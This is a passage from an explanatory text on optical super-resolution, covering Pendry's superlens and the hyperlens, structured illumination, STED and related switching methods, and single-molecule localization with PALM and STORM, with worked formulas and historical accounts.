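A probe has to scan a sample point by point, while a lens forms the whole image at once. In 1968 the Soviet physicist Victor Veselago worked out how light would behave in a material with a negative refractive index, which no known material had. Light entering such a material at an angle would bend back to the same side of the perpendicular to the surface that it came from. A flat slab with an index of −1 would therefore focus light from a nearby point once inside the slab and again on the far side.

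In 2000 John Pendry of Imperial College London calculated that this slab would restore the evanescent waves as well. An incoming evanescent wave builds up a resonant oscillation on the slab's far surface, as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. The field then grows inside the slab exactly as fast as it decays outside. A slab 40 nanometres thick would strengthen the field of our 50-nanometre stripes about 150 times, enough to cancel the decay over 40 nanometres of empty space. This growth doesn't violate conservation of energy, because an evanescent wave in a lossless slab carries no power in the direction in which it grows. If the slab had an index of exactly −1 and absorbed no light, the image would contain every detail of the object.

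Critics soon disputed both parts of the argument. In 2002 three physicists at the University of Texas at Austin argued that real light signals, which contain more than one frequency, could not refract negatively. Pendry and David Smith replied that the critics had tracked the interference pattern between the frequencies, which can move in a different direction from the energy. Microwave experiments in 2003 confirmed negative refraction.

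Nicolás García and Manuel Nieto-Vesperinas in Madrid made the more serious objection. In a perfect slab, finer details need stronger fields, with no upper limit, so the total energy would be infinite. They also argued that any absorption at all would destroy the effect. They were right that a perfect lens is impossible, but absorption stops the fields from growing only for the finest details. Coarser details that are still much smaller than the wavelength get through.

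How much gets through depends on the slab's thickness *D* and its absorption δ. (Strictly, δ is the imaginary part of the permittivity, which measures how a material responds to an electric field.) For details much finer than the wavelength, the stripes reach the image at half strength when their spacing is about

*d* = 2π*D* / ln(2/δ).

Smith and colleagues published an equivalent formula in 2003. The formula has a logarithm because finer stripes need exponentially more growth. Pendry's example was a 40-nanometre film of silver with δ about 0.4, for which the formula gives 156 nanometres.

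| Stripe spacing passed by a 40 nm slab | Absorption needed | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 156 nm | 0.4 | |
| 78 nm | 0.08 | 5 times |
| 39 nm | 0.0032 | 25 times |
| 20 nm | 0.000005 | about 600 times |

The slab's thickness matters just as much. To pass 50-nanometre stripes, a slab 500 nanometres thick would need an absorption as low as about 10⁻²⁷. Pendry's slab escapes the diffraction limit, but any real version has to stay in the near field, like a probe.

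### Silver films and the hyperlens

Silver was a practical choice because electric and magnetic effects separate over distances much shorter than a wavelength. For light of the right polarization, the slab then needs only a negative permittivity rather than a negative index, and silver has a negative permittivity naturally.

In 2005 Nicholas Fang, Xiang Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a silver film 35 nanometres thick as a superlens. They cut patterns into a chromium mask, covered it with 40 nanometres of clear plastic, and put the silver on top, followed by a light-sensitive layer to record the image. They then shone ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres through the mask. The film reproduced 60-nanometre lines that repeated every 120 nanometres. It also reproduced the word "NANO", whose lines were 40 nanometres wide on the mask and averaged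 89 nanometres in the recorded image. When they replaced the silver with more plastic, the lines spread to 321 nanometres.

The comparison clearly shows that the silver restored evanescent waves. The gain over an ordinary microscope was smaller than it sounds, since Abbe's formula gives a spacing of 130 nanometres at this ultraviolet wavelength with a lens of numerical aperture 1.4. The image was also the same size as the object and lay against the film, so the group had to develop the light-sensitive layer and scan it with a sharp mechanical tip to see it. In 2006 another group used a silicon carbide superlens and infrared light to image details a twentieth of the wavelength in size, and read the image with a scattering tip.

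The hyperlens was designed to remove the need for a second near-field instrument. It is a curved stack of thin metal and insulating layers, with permittivity that is negative across the layers and positive along them. In ordinary materials, very fine stripes can't travel because the squares of the two components of spatial frequency add up to a fixed total. In the stack, the difference between the squares is fixed instead, so both can be large and fine stripes can travel. As the wave moves outwards, the stripes spread apart in proportion to the radius. If they are coarse enough when they reach the outer surface, they continue through ordinary space to a normal lens.

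Zhang's group built a hyperlens in 2007 from 16 pairs of silver and aluminium oxide layers, each layer 35 nanometres thick, in a half-cylindrical groove in quartz. It magnified the spacing between two 35-nanometre-wide lines from 150 to 350 nanometres, which allowed a conventional microscope with a numerical aperture of 1.4 to resolve them in 365-nanometre light. Without the hyperlens, the lines appeared as one blur under the same microscope. The hyperlens therefore produced a far-field image of detail that the microscope could not resolve alone, but the original spacing was again only slightly below a standard limit, since Rayleigh's criterion gives 159 nanometres for that microscope. The object also had to sit on the inner surface of the groove, and this design magnified in only one direction, though later hyperlenses magnified in two.

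### What superlenses can do today

Tiny glass spheres are the simplest devices related to the superlens. In 2011 Zengbo Wang, Lin Li and colleagues at the University of Manchester laid spheres a few micrometres wide on a surface and looked through them with an ordinary white-light microscope. They reported seeing pores 50 nanometres across. Seeing a small, isolated feature is an easier test than separating two close ones, and later work that compared the images with calculated blurs found a resolution of about a sixth or a seventh of the wavelength. Researchers still disagree about how much the evanescent waves contribute. Each sphere shows only the small patch beneath it. LIG Nanowise, a company that grew out of the Manchester research, has sold a microscope with a lens of this kind.

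Silver superlenses suit chipmaking better than biology, because a chipmaker wants to transfer a pattern into a layer pressed close to the mask and doesn't need to see it from a distance. In 2018 the Institute of Optics and Electronics in Chengdu, China, completed a machine that uses silver films and 365-nanometre light to print lines 22 nanometres wide. The major chipmakers instead shortened the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres.

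The obvious way to improve a superlens is to cancel its absorption. Miller and Monticone list gain, meaning a material that adds energy to the light, as a way around several of the bounds in their tutorial. Engineers have put laser dyes into negative-index materials for this purpose, but the dyes also emit random light, which adds noise. In 2023 a group in Hong Kong that worked with Pendry got a similar effect by calculation. A wave that fades over time at the right rate passes through an absorbing material as if there were no loss, because energy stored from the earlier, stronger part of the wave makes up for what the material absorbs. The group reproduced the effect of such a wave by measuring the image at many ordinary frequencies and combining the results with suitable weights, which sharpened the images from a silicon carbide superlens.

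Calculation amplifies the noise along with the faded detail, though. As with better materials, the finest recoverable spacing depends on a logarithm, here that of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the simple slab, raising this ratio a hundredfold helps only as much as cutting the absorption tenfold.

### Why one escape became a tool

Synge and Pendry both found valid ways around Abbe's limit, but Synge's idea waited more than fifty years for the technology to test it optically, while Pendry's waited only five. Synge's method became a common instrument, largely because its remaining problems are easier to reduce. Halving the width of a scattering tip roughly halves the size of the smallest detail it can resolve. Halving the width of a hole cuts the light passing through by a factor of 64, a loss that was hard to overcome but that better fibres could partly offset. With a superlens, each halving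 of detail size means squaring the factor by which absorption must be reduced, and no metal comes close after the first step or two.

Materials scientists mostly study surfaces, and few instruments other than near-field probes could measure how a surface responds to light at a resolution of 20 nanometres. Biologists wanted to see inside cells, where neither a probe nor a superlens can reach. They had to get fine detail from light that had already travelled thousands of nanometres through the specimen.

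## Structured illumination and STED microscopy

Structured illumination and STED (stimulated emission depletion) microscopy both get past Abbe's limit from the far field, using visible light, ordinary lenses and fluorescent labels. They light the specimen with a pattern instead of evenly. Structured illumination in its basic form can at most double the resolution, while diffraction sets no limit on the resolution of STED, because the labels respond to the light differently in the two methods.

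### How stripes reveal finer stripes

Stripes of light and fine stripes in the specimen combine into a coarser pattern, called moiré, because the brightness at each point is the amount of label there times the strength of the light there. If the label forms stripes of spatial frequency *k* and the light forms stripes of spatial frequency *k*₁, the product contains the term

cos(2π*kx*) × cos(2π*k*₁*x*) = ½ cos(2π(*k* − *k*₁)*x*) + ½ cos(2π(*k* + *k*₁)*x*).

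The part with *k* − *k*₁ is the moiré pattern, and it is coarse whenever the two frequencies are close. For green light and a numerical aperture of 1.4, Abbe's limit is 179 nanometres, and the lens passes nothing finer. Under uniform light, label stripes 120 nanometres apart do not show up in the image. Under light stripes 200 nanometres apart, they produce a moiré pattern that repeats every 300 nanometres, which the lens passes. The operator knows the spacing of the light stripes, so a computer can work back from 300 nanometres to 120.

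A real specimen contains many frequencies. The camera records the ordinary image plus two copies that the stripes have shifted in frequency, one up and one down by *k*₁, all added together. Moving the stripes sideways by a third of their spacing between exposures changes how the three parts add up, so three exposures give three equations for three unknowns. The computer can then separate the parts and move the two copies back to their true frequencies. Stripes add detail only in the direction across them, so the operator usually takes three exposures at each of three stripe angles, nine in all.

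The lens passes frequencies up to *k*₀ = 2NA/λ, so light stripes of frequency *k*₁ can bring detail into range up to a frequency of *k*₀ + *k*₁. Finer stripes would reveal more, but the microscope makes them by crossing two beams sent through the same lens, and Abbe's limit applies to light on its way down to the specimen as well as on its way back. The stripes therefore can't be much finer than the finest the lens can resolve, so *k*₁ is at most about *k*₀, and the total is at most about 2*k*₀. For the lens in the example, that corresponds to a spacing of about 90 nanometres.

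The optical physicists Lukosz and Marchand suggested using light patterns in this way in 1963. In 2000 Mats Gustafsson, at the University of California, San Francisco, published images with twice the classical resolution. Confocal microscopes, which scan a focused spot and put a pinhole in front of the detector, are also limited in theory to twice the classical resolution, but they approach that limit only by discarding most of the light at the pinhole. Structured illumination uses all of the light, which makes it gentle enough for living cells. In *Super-resolution video microscopy of live cells by structured illumination*, Kner, Chhun and colleagues filmed proteins in living fruit-fly cells at 100-nanometre resolution, recording several hundred frames at up to 11 frames a second.

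### Removing the factor of two

The cap of two holds only if a fluorophore emits light in proportion to the light that falls on it, and in strong light it doesn't. A fluorophore takes a few nanoseconds to emit a photon after absorbing one, so it can't emit more than about 300 million photons a second however bright the light is, an effect called saturation.

In *Nonlinear structured-illumination microscopy* (2005), Gustafsson used saturation to get past the cap, as Heintzmann and two colleagues had proposed in 2002. The stripes of light have a smooth, wavy profile. If they are strong enough to saturate the label, the glow has broad, flat peaks separated by narrow dark valleys. A profile with such narrow features contains harmonics, which are additional stripes at two, three and more times the original frequency. These finer stripes exist in the glow, not in the illuminating light, so Abbe's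 limit doesn't apply to them. Each one mixes with the specimen's own pattern just as a finer set of light stripes would.

The gain in resolution depends on the kind of nonlinearity. If the glow were proportional to the square of the light's intensity, it would contain one new harmonic, and a polynomial response of order *s* gives *s* − 1 new harmonics. Saturation doesn't follow any polynomial, so in theory it produces infinitely many harmonics and unlimited resolution. Some nonlinear responses, such as two-photon fluorescence, bring no benefit. In that process, a molecule has to absorb two photons at once, so the glow follows the square of the intensity. But each photon needs only half the energy, which means nearly twice the wavelength, and the coarser light stripes cancel the gain.

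Gustafsson tested the method on fluorescent beads 50 nanometres wide, with light stripes 200 nanometres apart. He expected three harmonics to rise above the noise. The finest had four times the frequency of the light stripes, so in theory the method could reach about 5*k*₀. An isolated bead appeared 265 nanometres wide in the ordinary microscope and 59 nanometres wide with saturation, or 49 nanometres after he allowed for the bead's size. The method also resolved 19 separate beads in a small cluster that looked like a shapeless blob in the ordinary image.

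The beads were bright, long-lasting and stationary, and cells offer none of these advantages. The image took 108 exposures, with nine positions of the stripes at each of 12 angles, and the object must move less than 50 nanometres during them. The highest harmonics are also weak. Gustafsson calculated that the number of photons needed rises with the number of angles and with the inverse square of the weakest harmonic's strength. If that harmonic carries a twentieth of the signal, 12 angles require 12 × 20², or 4,800, times as many photons as a single ordinary image. One DNA stain he measured could emit about 50,000 photons per molecule, and a typical fluorophore under constant saturation would emit that many in less than a fifth of a millisecond. Saturating light also seemed to reduce the number of photons that at least some labels could emit. He concluded that the method had no hard limit,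 only "soft" ones set by noise and by how long the labels last.

### Switching molecules off with a ring of light

STED relies on a different nonlinear response. A fluorophore has a dark ground state and an excited state with more energy. Green light, for example, lifts it to the excited state, and a few nanoseconds later it drops back and emits a photon of slightly longer wavelength. But if a photon of a suitable energy passes while the molecule is excited, the molecule may drop back early and emit an identical photon. This is stimulated emission, the process that drives lasers. A filter in front of the detector blocks light of that wavelength, so the detector receives nothing from a molecule that drops back this way.

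The light that switches molecules off has a longer wavelength than the light that excites them, so its photons carry too little energy to excite a molecule from rest. A molecule that has just dropped to the ground state is still vibrating, and in principle the same light could excite it again. But the molecule loses this vibration in less than a trillionth of a second, after which the light can no longer excite it.

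A STED microscope scans the specimen with two beams. The first excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide, the smallest that diffraction allows. The second forms a ring around the same point and switches off the molecules it hits. To make the ring, a spiral plate delays the second beam's light by an amount that grows from zero to one wavelength around the circle. Light from opposite sides of the beam therefore reaches the centre half a wavelength out of step and cancels, which leaves a dark point. Only the molecules near that point can still glow. The detector records their light, the beams move a few nanometres, and the computer builds the image point by point.

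The ring is just as blurred as any other focused light, and nobody can make it narrower. But the microscopist can make it brighter. The brighter the ring, the closer to the centre its light is strong enough to switch molecules off. Hell, Willig and colleagues, in *Nanoscale Resolution with Focused Light*, define the saturation intensity *I*ₛ as the intensity at which a molecule is equally likely to be in either state. If *I* is the intensity at the crest of the ring, then the usual formula for the resolution, as *A special three-layer step-index fiber for building compact STED systems* (2019) gives it, is

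*d* ≈ λ / (2NA√(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ)).

The square root comes from the shape of the ring near its dark centre. Treat a cross-section of the ring as the finest stripes the lens can make, which repeat every λ/(2NA). At a small distance *x* from a dark line, their intensity is about *I* × (2πNA*x*/λ)². Half the molecules are off where this equals *I*ₛ. Measured between those points on either side, the glowing strip has a width of

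(2/π) × λ/(2NA) × √(*I*ₛ/*I*),

which is the formula for a strong beam, apart from the factor of 2/π. Without the ring, *I* is zero and the formula gives Abbe's limit. A tenfold improvement requires √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ) = 10, so *I*/*I*ₛ must be 99.

To turn this ratio into an amount of light, we need a value for *I*ₛ. *Achieving λ/10 Resolution CW STED Nanoscopy with a Ti:Sapphire Oscillator* (2012) measured about 14 to 24 megawatts per square centimetre for three labels. The table below uses the value for one of them, 17 megawatts per square centimetre, with a wavelength of 763 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4.

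| Improvement on λ/(2NA) | *I*/*I*ₛ needed | Resolution | Intensity at the crest, per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 273 nm | 0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 136 nm | 51 megawatts |
| 5 times | 24 | 55 nm | 410 megawatts |
| 10 times | 99 | 27 nm | 1.7 gigawatts |
| 20 times | 399 | 14 nm | 6.8 gigawatts |
| 100 times | 9,999 | 2.7 nm | 170 gigawatts |

These intensities are enormous, but the light required for finer detail grows more slowly than it does with other ways of getting past Abbe's limit. Once the beam is strong, halving the size of the smallest visible detail takes four times the light, whereas halving the width of the hole in a near-field microscope cuts the light passing through it by a factor of 64.

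The centre of the ring also has to be very dark. With *I*/*I*ₛ at 99, stray light at the centre only 1 percent as intense as the crest would switch off about half the molecules that are supposed to shine. At 20 times Abbe's resolution, a quarter of a percent would be enough. Tissue bends light unevenly and tends to fill in the dark point, so the best resolution is harder to reach deep inside a specimen.

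### From a Soviet patent to a working microscope

V. A. Okhonin, of the Institute of Biophysics in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, applied for a Soviet patent on the idea in April 1986. The patent appeared in 1991 but attracted little attention, and it doesn't seem to have led to a working microscope.

Stefan Hell, a physicist who trained in Heidelberg, arrived at the same idea without knowing of the patent. In his autobiographical essay *Stefan W. Hell*, he recalls finding light microscopy a boring nineteenth-century subject in which the diffraction limit was the only interesting problem left. He reasoned that, with so much new physics since Abbe, at least one phenomenon had to offer a way past the limit. He first tried pointing two lenses at the specimen from opposite sides. This made the focus three to four times sharper along the microscope's axis, but it didn't break the diffraction limit.

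Hell then concluded that no change in how light travels or focuses would be enough, and began to look for a suitable property of the fluorescent molecules. The Nobel lecture *Nanoscopy with Focused Light* (Hell, 2015) dates the discovery to Saturday 6 November 1993, in Turku, Finland, when Hell found the answer on a page about stimulated emission in a quantum optics textbook. Einstein had predicted stimulated emission in 1917, and dye lasers, which depend on stimulated emission from fluorescent molecules, had existed since 1966. The method also needed good scanning microscopes and well-synchronized lasers, but much of the delay was probably because hardly anyone was looking for a way past the diffraction limit.

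In *Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission* (1994), Hell and Wichmann proposed a microscope that would resolve 35 nanometres in the far field. In the first experiment, reported in *Subdiffraction resolution in far-field fluorescence microscopy* (1999), Klar and Hell used a single offset beam to switch off molecules on one side of the spot, which improved the resolution only from 150 to 106 nanometres. That factor of 1.4 was smaller than the gain Gustafsson achieved with linear stripes a year later, but the result mattered because STED's improvement, unlike his, was not limited to a factor of two.

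Klar, Jakobs and colleagues (2000) got a stronger result in *Fluorescence microscopy with diffraction resolution barrier broken by stimulated emission*. They shrank the spot to as little as a sixth of its length along the axis and half its width. Because an ordinary spot is much longer than it is wide, this left a nearly round spot 90 to 110 nanometres across, with an eighteenth of the original volume. They also imaged live cells. The sixfold improvement in resolution cited in some popular accounts applies only along the axis.

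By 2005, eleven years after the proposal, STED had reached the 30-nanometre range. In 2009 Hell's group achieved a resolution below 6 nanometres in diamond. The emitters were flaws in the crystal, each a nitrogen atom beside a missing carbon atom, which light can switch on and off almost indefinitely. In 2012 the group narrowed the glowing region to 2.4 nanometres, about a three-hundredth of the 775-nanometre wavelength of the switching light. The flaws are smaller than a nanometre, but biologists cannot attach one to a protein without the surrounding crystal.

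### Why few people believed it

When Hell told the head of the Turku laboratory that the idea worked, the reply was "On paper," according to Deffke (2009), in *Outsmarting optical boundaries*, a profile from the Max Planck Society. In *Autobiography Stefan Hell*, Hell recalls that a European agency turned down a proposal to build the microscope in 1995. *Nature* and *Science* both declined to publish the results of 2000, and by then Hell had made nearly 30 unsuccessful job applications. The Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen had meanwhile given Hell a small research group, where the STED microscope was built and tested.

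Nearly all of this comes from Hell, either directly or through interviews, and the accounts rarely include the sceptics' reasons, some of which were good. In 1978 Christoph Cremer, a biophysicist who later supported Hell's first grant application, co-authored a proposal to focus light to an almost infinitely sharp point with a hologram. Hell saw at once that the laws of light propagation ruled this out. Anyone who had read a few such proposals would have been wary of the next. "On paper" was also a fair description in 1993, when nobody knew whether common labels would survive a beam strong enough to switch them off reliably. But that uncertainty was a reason to do the experiment, which cost much less than many that funders supported at the time.

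### Broken or circumvented?

Klar and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamentally broken" the diffraction barrier. The trade magazine Laser Focus World went further with the headline *New resolution law for far-field fluorescence microscopy discards the diffraction limit*. But when Hell shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Nobel Prize's *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope* stated that "Abbe's equation still holds but has been bypassed just the same."

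The argument for "bypassed" is that STED doesn't change how light behaves. The excitation spot, the ring and the image of each molecule on the detector are all as blurred as Abbe's theory requires. Two molecules 30 nanometres apart still produce overlapping spots on the detector, but the microscope can tell them apart because one is in its dark state while the other shines. STED therefore separates neighbouring details by the state of the molecules instead of by where their light lands, as earlier microscopes did. Methods that switch on single molecules at random and then locate each one use the same principle.

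Those who prefer "broken" can point out that most scientists took the limit to mean that no microscope with ordinary lenses would ever show details much smaller than 200 nanometres. They didn't restrict this to molecules that all shine together, and STED showed that they were wrong. When Hell asked a Heidelberg physicist to support a grant application, the physicist assumed the project must involve near-field microscopy, and stared when Hell answered "far-field only".

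Some microscopists use "break" more narrowly, for methods that leave no fixed cap on resolution. By that standard, linear structured illumination only extends the limit, because Abbe's formula applies to both the illumination and the image, and so still caps the resolution. Saturated structured illumination and STED do break the limit, because their theoretical resolution keeps improving as the light gets stronger. Hell points out that in practice the resolution can't get finer than the size of a molecule, the smallest thing that light can switch.

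In 1873 Abbe derived how finely a lens can separate details under certain conditions, and he also predicted that no microscope would ever do significantly better. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the two. The derivation is still correct and only the prediction was false, so STED does not show that a law of physics was wrong. Hell adapts the equation carved on Abbe's memorial in Jena by adding the square root to it. The new equation keeps λ/(2NA) as a factor, so a shorter wavelength or a wider lens still improves resolution.

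### The cost in light

For the label in the table, a tenfold improvement takes 1.7 gigawatts per square centimetre, about 17 billion times the intensity of direct sunlight. The beam covers less than a thousandth of a millimetre and moves on quickly, so it doesn't simply burn the specimen. But intense light can destroy fluorophores (bleaching) and poison or heat living cells. Jahr, Velicky and Danzl (2024) say that ever higher resolution increases the light burden, and they review ways to reduce it, including chemical protection for the labels and better-planned illumination. For example, a microscope can first scan with a weak ring and use full power only where it has found some label.

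This drawback helps to explain why everyday resolution is well short of the diamond record. In 2014 Hell gave the standard as 20 to 40 nanometres, depending on the label and its surroundings. *Nanoscale fluorescence imaging of biological ultrastructure via molecular anchoring and physical expansion* (2022) puts the practical range at 40 to 110 nanometres sideways and 70 to 300 along the optical axis. That review promotes a rival method, in which biologists swell the specimen before imaging it, while Hell was describing a technique his own laboratory had spent two decades improving. Most users probably get results somewhere between the two. Fast imaging also reduces resolution. Hell's group filmed movements inside living nerve cells at 65 to 70 nanometres, according to the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences' *About Stefan Hell's research*.

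Even so, a resolution of 40 nanometres is enough to show details that an ordinary microscope can't. HIV particles are about 140 nanometres across, so each one normally appears as a featureless blur. STED images showed that Env, a protein on the surface of the virus, gathers in one place on mature particles, which are ready to infect a cell, but is more spread out on immature ones.

One way to reduce the intensity is to use a dark state that lasts longer. Stimulated emission has to happen before the excited state decays, which takes only nanoseconds, so the ring must deliver its photons very quickly. If the states last longer, the same number of photons can arrive over a longer time, and *I*ₛ falls in proportion.

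| Method | How molecules become dark | How long the states last | Typical *I*ₛ, per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| STED | Stimulated emission | Nanoseconds | Megawatts |
| Ground-state depletion | Light traps them in a long-lived dark state | Microseconds | Kilowatts |
| RESOLFT with switchable proteins | Light changes the molecule's shape | Milliseconds | Watts |

RESOLFT is Hell's name for all methods that use reversible switching, though people mostly use it for the versions with switchable proteins. These need about a millionth of the intensity that STED does, so a microscope can spread its laser over many dark points at once, as long as the points are further apart than the diffraction limit. One such instrument used about 114,000 of them to image a living cell in two seconds. But the biologist has to use special labels that survive repeated switching, and each switch takes longer than in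 STED. Switchable proteins also help structured illumination. In 2012 Rego, Gustafsson and colleagues used one in place of saturation and reached a resolution of about 50 nanometres in cells.

A microscope can also avoid strong light by changing how it collects the fluorescence. In *Structured detection microscopy*, Booth, Clunies-Ross and colleagues (2026) put a plate behind the lens to delay the light in two opposite quarters of the beam by half a wavelength. Each molecule then appears as four bright lobes around a dark centre, instead of one bright spot. In an ordinary image, a small change in the separation of two very close molecules has the most effect where the spot is brightest and shot noise is strongest. The plate shifts this effect mainly to dark parts of the image, where there is less noise to hide it.

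The team tested the microscope on strands of DNA with a cluster of 20 fluorophores at each end. For strands 50 nanometres long, they measured the distance between the clusters with a typical error of 39 nanometres, which they call the resolution. The diffraction limit of their microscope was 217 nanometres in theory and 244 in practice. They estimate that more light and less background could reduce the error to below 5 nanometres.

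However, an error in a measured distance is closer to localization precision than to resolution. The analysis assumed that each blur contained exactly two emitters of equal brightness. With the plate removed, the same analysis gave an error of 64 nanometres, still far below the diffraction limit. The plate improved the result by a factor of 1.6, and most of the remaining gain over the diffraction limit came from knowing what the object was. In a cell, a biologist seldom knows how many molecules a blurred spot contains.

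## Locating single molecules: PALM, STORM and MINFLUX

In a STED microscope, a ring of light determines which molecules glow. PALM (photoactivated localization microscopy) and STORM (stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy) instead switch molecules on at random. A weak flash switches on a few scattered molecules, a camera photographs them, and a computer finds the centre of each blurred spot. Those molecules then go dark, and the next flash switches on others. After thousands of rounds, the computer plots all the centres as one image. Both methods drop Abbe's assumption that all the points shine at once. MINFLUX, which came ten years later, finds each centre with far fewer photons.

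### How precisely a camera can locate one molecule

Abbe's limit doesn't restrict how well an observer can locate a single emitter, provided the observer knows that it is alone. If the blurred spot has a standard deviation *s*, averaging the positions of *N* photons gives a localization precision of

σ ≈ *s*/√*N*.

If *s* is 90 nanometres and the camera detects 900 photons, σ is 90/30, or 3 nanometres. Reducing σ to 1 nanometre takes 8,100 photons, nine times as many.

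Analyzing the same photons differently wouldn't improve the precision. Fisher information measures how much information a set of data contains about an unknown quantity, and its inverse is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. For a bell-shaped spot, each photon contributes 1/*s*² of information about the position, so *N* photons contribute *N*/*s*². The variance therefore can't be lower than *s*²/*N*, which simple averaging achieves.

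Real cameras do worse. Mortensen, Churchman and colleagues (2010), in *Optimized localization analysis for single-molecule tracking and super-resolution microscopy*, give the variance for a common way of fitting the spot as

σ² = (*s*ₐ²/*N*) × (16/9 + 8π*s*ₐ²*b*²/(*Na*²)), where *s*ₐ² = *s*² + *a*²/12.

Here *a* is the width of a pixel and *b*² is the number of background photons per pixel. The term *a*²/12 appears because the camera records only which pixel a photon hit. The factor 16/9 comes from the fitting method, which gives every pixel equal weight even though shot noise is larger in the bright ones. A maximum-likelihood fit weights the pixels correctly, and the team showed with fluorescent beads that it reaches the limit set by Fisher information. Many of the cameras also amplify the signal in a way that doubles the variance. The table adds these losses one at a time, for pixels 100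 nanometres wide and five background photons per pixel.

| Losses included | σ from 900 photons | σ from 100 photons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 nm | 9.0 nm |
| Pixels | 3.2 nm | 9.5 nm |
| Pixels and equal-weight fit | 4.2 nm | 12.6 nm |
| All of these and background | 4.3 nm | 16.1 nm |
| All of these and camera amplification | 6.1 nm | 22.8 nm |

Background hardly affects the bright molecule but clearly affects the dim one. Thompson, Larson and Webb (2002) found in *Precise nanometer localization analysis for individual fluorescent probes* that when background dominates, the localization error varies as 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*, so losing half the photons doubles the error.

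Another error, which σ doesn't include, comes from fluorophores that can't rotate freely. They emit light unevenly, which can shift the centre of each spot by tens of nanometres, and collecting more photons doesn't correct the shift.

### The missing part was a switch

The square-root rule is much older than these microscopes. *Nanometer resolution imaging and tracking of fluorescent molecules with minimal photon fluxes* (Balzarotti, Eilers and colleagues, 2016) cites Werner Heisenberg's 1930 book on quantum theory among its sources for the rule. By the late 1980s, biophysicists were using the rule to follow small particles with nanometre precision.

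To locate single molecules, researchers had to detect them one at a time. William Moerner and Lothar Kador did this in 1989 at IBM's laboratory in San Jose, California, by measuring the light that a single pentacene molecule absorbed in a crystal cooled with liquid helium. At such temperatures each molecule absorbs only a very narrow range of colours, which depends slightly on its surroundings, so a finely tuned laser can pick out one molecule among many.

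In 1995, Betzig proposed a microscope based on this kind of selection. A year earlier, he and Harald Hess had used differences in colour to separate closely packed points of light in a semiconductor. The microscope would likewise separate the molecules inside one blurred spot by some optical property, find the centre of each, and plot the centres. But nobody knew of a property that could separate the thousands of labelled proteins in a cell.

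For several years, therefore, researchers could locate a single molecule precisely but could not resolve many molecules close together. In 2003 a group located single dyes on a walking motor protein with a precision of 1.5 nanometres. Other groups separated overlapping molecules by waiting for them to blink or bleach, but this worked for only two to five molecules in a spot, according to *Stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy (STORM) provides sub-diffraction-limit image resolution* (Rust, Bates and Zhuang, 2006).

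The solution came from fluorescent proteins that light can switch on. In 1997 Moerner and colleagues found that violet light could revive single molecules of a modified green fluorescent protein after they had gone dark. Two other useful proteins followed in 2002. George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz, at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), engineered one that stays dark until violet light activates it. Researchers in Japan discovered the other, Kaede, by accident when they left a sample of a green coral protein on the bench and sunlight turned it red. Cells can make these proteins themselves, already attached to whatever protein a biologist wants to see.

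Betzig had left academic research in the 1990s. According to NIH's *New Light Microscope Can View Protein Arrangement in Cell Structures*, he and Harald Hess conceived PALM while working independently, then built it with Patterson, Lippincott-Schwartz and others. Betzig, Patterson and colleagues (2006) published the method in *Imaging Intracellular Fluorescent Proteins at Nanometer Resolution*, within weeks of two other groups publishing similar ones. Rust and colleagues called theirs STORM and used dyes instead of proteins. Samuel Hess, Girirajan and Mason (2006) tested the third version, FPALM, with the protein from Patterson and Lippincott-Schwartz in *Ultra-High Resolution Imaging by Fluorescence Photoactivation Localization Microscopy*. The review *Deep Learning for Localization Microscopy in 2D and 3D* counts four groups that year. The fourth is probably the group that developed PAINT,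 in which dyes from the surrounding liquid stick briefly to the specimen and glow while attached.

The fact that so many groups developed the method at once suggests that a lack of suitable labels had delayed it, rather than a lack of interest, as with STED. Betzig had described localization microscopy eleven years before anyone could make it work in cells, but once suitable proteins existed, it took only about four years.

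### One PALM image, frame by frame

One of the first PALM images showed lysosomes, the compartments in which a cell breaks down waste. Betzig's team made monkey kidney cells produce a lysosome membrane protein with Kaede attached, then fixed the cells and cut them into slices 50 to 80 nanometres thick. They lit each slice with light that reflected inside the glass beneath it, so that only the evanescent wave reached the specimen. This wave, which Einstein thought would spoil Synge's microscope, reduced the background here because it lit only what lay close to the glass.

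A laser at 561 nanometres, which excites only the activated form of Kaede, stayed on throughout. The first frames showed a few separate spots from molecules that had already switched to that form. The team recorded them, one frame every half second to a second, until most had bleached. A brief pulse from a second laser, at 405 nanometres, then activated a few more. The pulse had to be weak enough to keep the spots from overlapping, but activating too few molecules at a time made the experiment take even longer. The team repeated this cycle until there were no molecules left to activate.

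A typical data set had 10,000 to more than 100,000 frames, took 2 to 12 hours, and gave the positions of 100,000 to more than a million molecules. Adding up the raw frames produced the same blurred picture as an ordinary microscope. For the PALM image, the computer fitted each spot, added up its photons from every frame it appeared in, and redrew it as a smaller spot whose width was the uncertainty in that molecule's position. This ranged from 2 to 25 nanometres.

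Where the slice cut straight across a lysosome's membrane, the best-located molecules lay along a line about 10 nanometres wide. This is good evidence of resolution as well as precision, because neither drift nor fitting errors had blurred the line. But it used only the brightest molecules, and including dimmer ones makes the image less sharp. The team also compared PALM with electron microscopy on the same slices, using a label that belongs inside mitochondria. The labelled molecules reached up to the outer membrane, which is about 20 nanometres thick, but not into it.

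### From precision to resolution in STORM

In the STORM experiment, Rust and colleagues measured precision and resolution separately. They used a pair of dyes, Cy3 and Cy5, as the label. Red light makes Cy5 glow and then switches it off, and green light switches it back on if Cy3 is next to it. The pair lasted for hundreds of cycles, so the researchers could locate the same molecule repeatedly.

Each cycle produced about 3,000 photons, which should have given a precision of 4 nanometres. Over 20 cycles, however, the measured positions of a single pair had a standard deviation of 8 nanometres. The team attributed most of the difference to microscope stage movement that they had not fully corrected. A cloud of positions with that spread is about 18 nanometres wide at half its height, so they estimated that they could distinguish two molecules 20 nanometres apart. They tested this with pairs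 placed 46 nanometres apart along strands of DNA. The two clouds were clearly separate, and the average distance between them was 41 nanometres, compared with the 40 expected for slightly bent strands.

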